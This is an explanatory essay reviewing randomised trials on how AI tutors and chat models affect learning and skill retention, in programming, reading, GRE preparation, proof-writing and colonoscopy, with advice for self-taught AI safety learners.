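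Students found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful for solving the exercise than Iris, and Bassner and colleagues call this a "comfort trap". In announcing *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), TUM adds that unrestricted use hides "less learning", which goes beyond the test results. The trial does show that learners can't judge their progress by finished exercises, since ChatGPT users scored more than twice as high on the exercise as students without AI but knew no more afterwards. Only Iris significantly raised students' intrinsic motivation compared with no AI, which could matter over months of studying alone.

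The two experiments may have had different results because their no-AI groups fared differently. In Shen and Tamkin's study, 22 of the 26 people without AI finished both tasks, so most of them solved the problems they struggled with. The Munich students without AI averaged 30%, and many of them presumably stayed stuck. People can learn from errors they resolve, but an afternoon of failing at an exercise may teach them no more than watching ChatGPT do it. If this explanation is right, a learner should start each ARENA exercise alone and ask for a hint before getting hopelessly stuck.

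### Skills that never form and skills that fade

The two kinds of loss need different remedies, though people often call both "deskilling". Someone who never learned to write a causal mask needs to learn how, while someone who could write one last year but can't now needs occasional practice.

Most of the evidence about learners points to skills that never form. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI assistance with 26 who didn't. The assisted students wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but got 41% on a quiz about what they remembered, against 53%. Only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own program straight after the session, compared with 85% of the others. The gap on the quiz was the same 48 hours later, so the assisted students had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

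Little direct evidence shows that programmers lose skills they already had. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found only industry usage data and people's own reports. The most discussed study of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the season or a change in the patients could explain the drop. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* add that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which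 would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. After the AI was removed, the doctors found polyps about as often as they had at the start. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study that followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline, although the researchers included people who developed the AI system. The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work in a period when the doctors were using AI for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was removed. Any loss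 may therefore be temporary.

The inexperienced doctors studied by Pedersen and colleagues are closer to someone learning to code. They found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI and 39.5% with it. When they later worked without it, the rate was 36.3%, but almost none of that gain over the starting rate remained after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. Months of working with a tool that pointed out polyps hadn't measurably taught the doctors to find more by themselves. However, spotting polyps on a video is very different from writing a training loop, and a few of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

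### Giving up sooner

A learner can also lose patience, which matters a great deal to someone who will often be stuck. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had each answer. Then the researchers removed the model without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping was a measure of giving up.

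In the first experiment, participants who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems without it, compared with 74% for the others, but the way the researchers excluded people may have left weaker participants in the AI group. The second experiment corrected this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could be chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, participants who had lost the AI solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. Unaided performance was worse after AI use in all three experiments, but the evidence that people gave up more is less consistent.

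The way people used the model seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Again, people chose how to use the model, so these comparisons can mislead. Those who had it available but said they didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the 77% in the group without AI, although both groups had practised in much the same way. The non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

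These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect persists until the next day or builds up over months of study. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. ARENA problems can take an hour, so a learner who notices the urge to open the chat after two minutes can set a timer for 20 minutes, write down what they have tried, and do the last exercise of the day with the chat closed.

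## What trials found when learners were tested without the model

People who study alone for months need to remember what they learn, but few of the coding experiments tested anyone even a week later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students straight after a study session and again a week later. Students who could use ChatGPT while they studied did better both times.

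### Learning about an unfamiliar topic

The 211 participants were undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, working in supervised computer labs. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about a randomly chosen topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. About half could also use AI, and had a ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o. All the students then took a five-question test without AI. They returned a week later, not expecting another test. This time they answered ten questions and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

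Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group's average of 50%. These gains are 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations (SD), but the tests were so short that each gain amounts to little more than a third of a question. About 30% of the students with access never used it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the effect on those who did was 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

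Both results are somewhat uncertain. Students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test, and excluding the rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identified them. Nobody was caught breaking the rules or admitted to it in the second session, but a gain as large as the one there would occur by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

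In the trial, students with AI access learned more but rated their own knowledge no higher than students without it did, which is some evidence against the fear that chat models inflate confidence. After the second test, the students with access guessed that AI had raised their score by 3 points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

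A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the users by what they had asked for. The seven who had the model do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote a week later were rated slightly below the control group's. Their test scores also went from above the control average to below it, though seven people are too few to be sure of either result. The 46 who used the model for explanations and feedback kept most of their test lead over the control group, which fell from 0.34 to 0.24 SD. Students chose how to use the model, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The sorting is also uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same logs, it put 18 students rather than seven in the group that had AI do the work.

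This is fairly similar to what someone learning about AI safety does when they read up on a new research area and write a summary, but it is a poorer guide to learning linear algebra, where each topic depends on the last.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also studied reading. They gave 334 university students in Berlin two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook and paid them according to how well they did on an exam. One group had only the text, one also had an AI tutor throughout, and one got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait.

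The Berlin result is some evidence against the advice to struggle alone first. Early help may improve the rest of a reading session, because a reader who misunderstands the second paragraph gets less from every paragraph that depends on it. A learner stuck on a coding exercise, by contrast, is at least practising something they will need later. The result is a good reason to keep the chat open while reading a hard paper, but it doesn't show when to open it during an ARENA exercise.

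Melumad and Yun (2025) compared chat models with web search by having people read about everyday subjects, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then write advice for someone else. Those who had learned from a model's summary wrote shorter and more generic advice than those who had followed links. Contractor and Reyes's students had a text to read and the web to search as well as the model, so they could use the model to supplement other sources instead of replacing them.

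### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these trials and used the newest models. In summer 2026, it tested 2,383 people on questions written for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Participants answered 27 quantitative or verbal questions and reviewed their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Finally, they answered 27 new questions unaided. The AI tutors ran on models ranging from GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to Gemma 4 31B, a small model with public weights.

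After adjustment for starting scores, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points more than the videos did. That is between one and two extra correct answers, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting scores. Human tutoring raised scores by 7.04 points more than the videos did.

Northcutt and colleagues counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the data could rule out a difference of more than 4.09 points in either direction. Over both sections together, AI tutoring was 0.58 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 behind to 1.03 ahead, which is within the limit. In the verbal section alone it was 2.19 points behind, and the interval extended to 4.31 behind, past that section's limit of 3.89. The standard is loose, since 4.09 points is two thirds of the total gain from AI tutoring. The comparison also includes only 140 human tutoring sessions, and a simpler analysis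 that allowed for students sharing a tutor didn't establish equivalence in either section. The evidence that AI tutoring beats the videos is much stronger than the evidence that it matches a human tutor.

No group spent the hour working through practice questions with an answer key, which is the comparison someone without a tutor would want. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice that a learner could do with a book. In the quantitative sessions, students who got ten more practice problems right gained about 5.6 points more, although this may be because keener students both solved more problems and learned more. Northcutt and colleagues gave the final test at the end of the same session and didn't test retention, so the gain could have faded within days.

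The AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. Students disputed 523 of the 21,769 quantitative problems they answered (2.4%) and 120 of the 23,694 verbal ones (0.5%). These figures aren't error rates, because a student can dispute a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Students using GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11% of quantitative problems. Northcutt and colleagues still found no reliable difference in learning between the 12 AI tutors that taught both the quantitative and verbal sections, which suggests that having the very best model matters little for material at this level.

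Northcutt and colleagues excluded 1,441 records and kept 2,469 sessions. The largest group of exclusions, 612, had starting scores outside the permitted range. They also removed 186 sessions in which students had barely used their AI tutor, which is more worrying because dropping reluctant users could make the tutor look better. When they put 184 of those sessions back, the gap between AI and human tutoring shrank from 0.58 to 0.43 points.

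Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts, funded the study and recruited participants through its parent company's careers platform. It has a commercial interest in evaluations that AI developers will want to use. It released the data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

The tutors had an easier job than they would have teaching machine learning, because they received each student's marked test, which showed them what to work on, and were instructed to teach the method rather than hand over answers. A self-taught learner can imitate this by taking a test unaided and giving the model the mistakes. Finding a good test is harder, because interpretability research has nothing like the GRE's supply of questions with known answers.

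### Better homework, no better exams

In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed a university course in which students learn to write mathematical proofs. Their system, GPTutor, combined two tools. One was a chatbot built on GPT-4o and instructed to ask guiding questions and give partial hints. The other reviewed proofs only after students had written them, and attached comments to the passages that needed work.

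A randomly chosen half of 155 volunteers got access to the model after the first midterm exam, and the rest got it after the second. Between those exams, when only the early group had access, it scored about 2.7 points higher on homework than the late group. The early group then scored 2.3 points lower on the second midterm and 2.5 points higher on the third. Each exam difference could easily be due to chance.

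Chen and colleagues also compared students' scores on the third midterm with how much they had used each tool beforehand. Scores were about 3 points lower for every 100 additional chatbot messages, after adjusting for students' previous exam scores and their confidence at the start. Heavier use of the proof reviewer was not linked to lower scores. Chen and colleagues point out that struggling students may both ask for more help and do worse, so this doesn't show that the chatbot did harm. If it did, the reason is unlikely to be that it gave students finished solutions. Two people checked 80 conversations and found that the chatbot had followed its instructions to withhold answers in all of them, although some students kept pressing for one.

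This trial followed real coursework for weeks and involved proofs, which are close to the mathematics in the more theoretical parts of AI safety. However, students could use any other AI tool for their homework, so the late group was probably not working without AI. That would make any benefit or harm look smaller.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some students used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, some used a safeguarded version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct answers, and some had only their notes and textbook. Compared with the notes-and-textbook group, practice scores were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 and 127% higher with the safeguarded version.

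When the students took an exam without AI, those who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Contractor and Reyes convert this to 0.19 standard deviations, which is a smaller effect than 17% sounds. The safeguarded version prevented this harm, but students who used it did only about as well on the exam as classmates who had a textbook and no AI, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores.

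### Why the same model helped in one trial and hurt in another

Developers in Shen and Tamkin's study scored much lower on their quiz after using GPT-4o, while students in Contractor and Reyes's study scored higher after using the same model. Both studies allowed up to 35 minutes. The table lists both studies with the other trials.

| Trial | Task and instructions | What the comparison group had | Unaided test | Effect of AI |
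|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish two coding tasks as fast as possible | Web search | Debugging, reading code and concepts, straight after | −0.74 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic and write an essay, with prizes linked to scores | Web search and a text | Facts and mechanisms, straight after and a week later | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | Study a textbook for an exam with paid results | The textbook | 25 questions on the material | +0.23 SD |
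| Northcutt and colleagues | One hour of tutoring, for a flat fee | Unrelated videos | New GRE questions, straight after | About +0.3 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solve practice problems in class | Notes and a textbook | Mathematics exam | −0.19 SD, or −0.01 SD with safeguards |
| Chen and colleagues | Write proofs for homework | Any other tools | Midterm exams | No clear difference |

Instructions and rewards probably account for part of the difference. Someone who has to finish quickly has good reason to ask for complete code. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, so leaving the work to the model could reduce their chance of winning a prize. The research assistant classified only seven of their AI users as leaving the work to the model. By contrast, half of the developers whose recordings Shen and Tamkin sorted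 fell into the low-scoring patterns of having the model write or debug their code.

The time learners spend working also matters. Contractor and Reyes's students used nearly all of their 35 minutes with or without AI, since they had little else to do. Those with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, people can stop early when AI saves them time. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got the same scores as those students.

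The results may also differ because the tests measured different skills. Shen and Tamkin's assistant spared people the errors that would have taught them to debug, and the quiz then tested debugging. In the Turkish classes, GPT-4 could solve the kind of problem on the exam. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly saved effort on writing, while their multiple-choice tests covered facts and mechanisms they could learn by reading. This explanation fits most of the table, but the second essays complicate it, because students who had spent less time writing wrote slightly better a week later. Undergraduates have years of practice at essays, so half an hour less may not matter when they know more about the subject, but a beginner who has written three training loops doesn't have that much practice to rely on.

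The results also depend on what the comparison group did. Almost any teaching should beat an hour of unrelated videos, but it is hard to outperform classmates who may be using ChatGPT at home.

No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The best evidence on how people use a model comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected. In each, researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool as a tutor. In four of the experiments, this raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest gain came in an experiment with 95 undergraduates, where some of those using AI got a structured sequence of prompts. The Munich trial found no gain from its hint-giving tutor over ChatGPT.

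The other intervention that failed was written advice on using ChatGPT to learn, which Franco and colleagues gave to some students of Esperanto. Those students pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve. Written guidance did help in an experiment by Gallegos, by 0.22 SD. Still, following a fixed routine may be safer than resolving to use the model well.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 student trials other than their own and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average mixes ordinary chat models with specially designed tutors and excludes trials of working professionals, such as Shen and Tamkin's. Still, the result makes it unlikely that chat models generally stop students from learning.

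### From one session to several months

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models and found that only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Evidence was thinnest on whether people remember what they learned or can apply it to new problems, the two things a future researcher most needs.

A few trials have run longer. In one by Google's LearnLM team, which Contractor and Reyes include in their average, classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks and gained 0.26 SD. But those students had a teacher and a timetable. None of these trials recruited people teaching themselves AI safety, who set their own goals and can go months without a test. Such learners may care more about the subject than paid participants do, which should make them less likely to leave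 the work to a model, but they may also be in a hurry to finish a project or an application, which would make them more like the developers Shen and Tamkin studied.

Machine learning is also cumulative, unlike a single session on carbon capture, so a small loss or gain at the start could grow. A learner who half understands matrix rank will have trouble with attention heads a month later. The closest thing to a long trial in a related subject is a five-month high school Python course described by Adak and colleagues. Students did better on an unaided final exam when an algorithm adapted the order and difficulty of their practice problems than when the order was fixed. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the result supports adapting the exercises but can't show whether the students would have learned more without the tutor.
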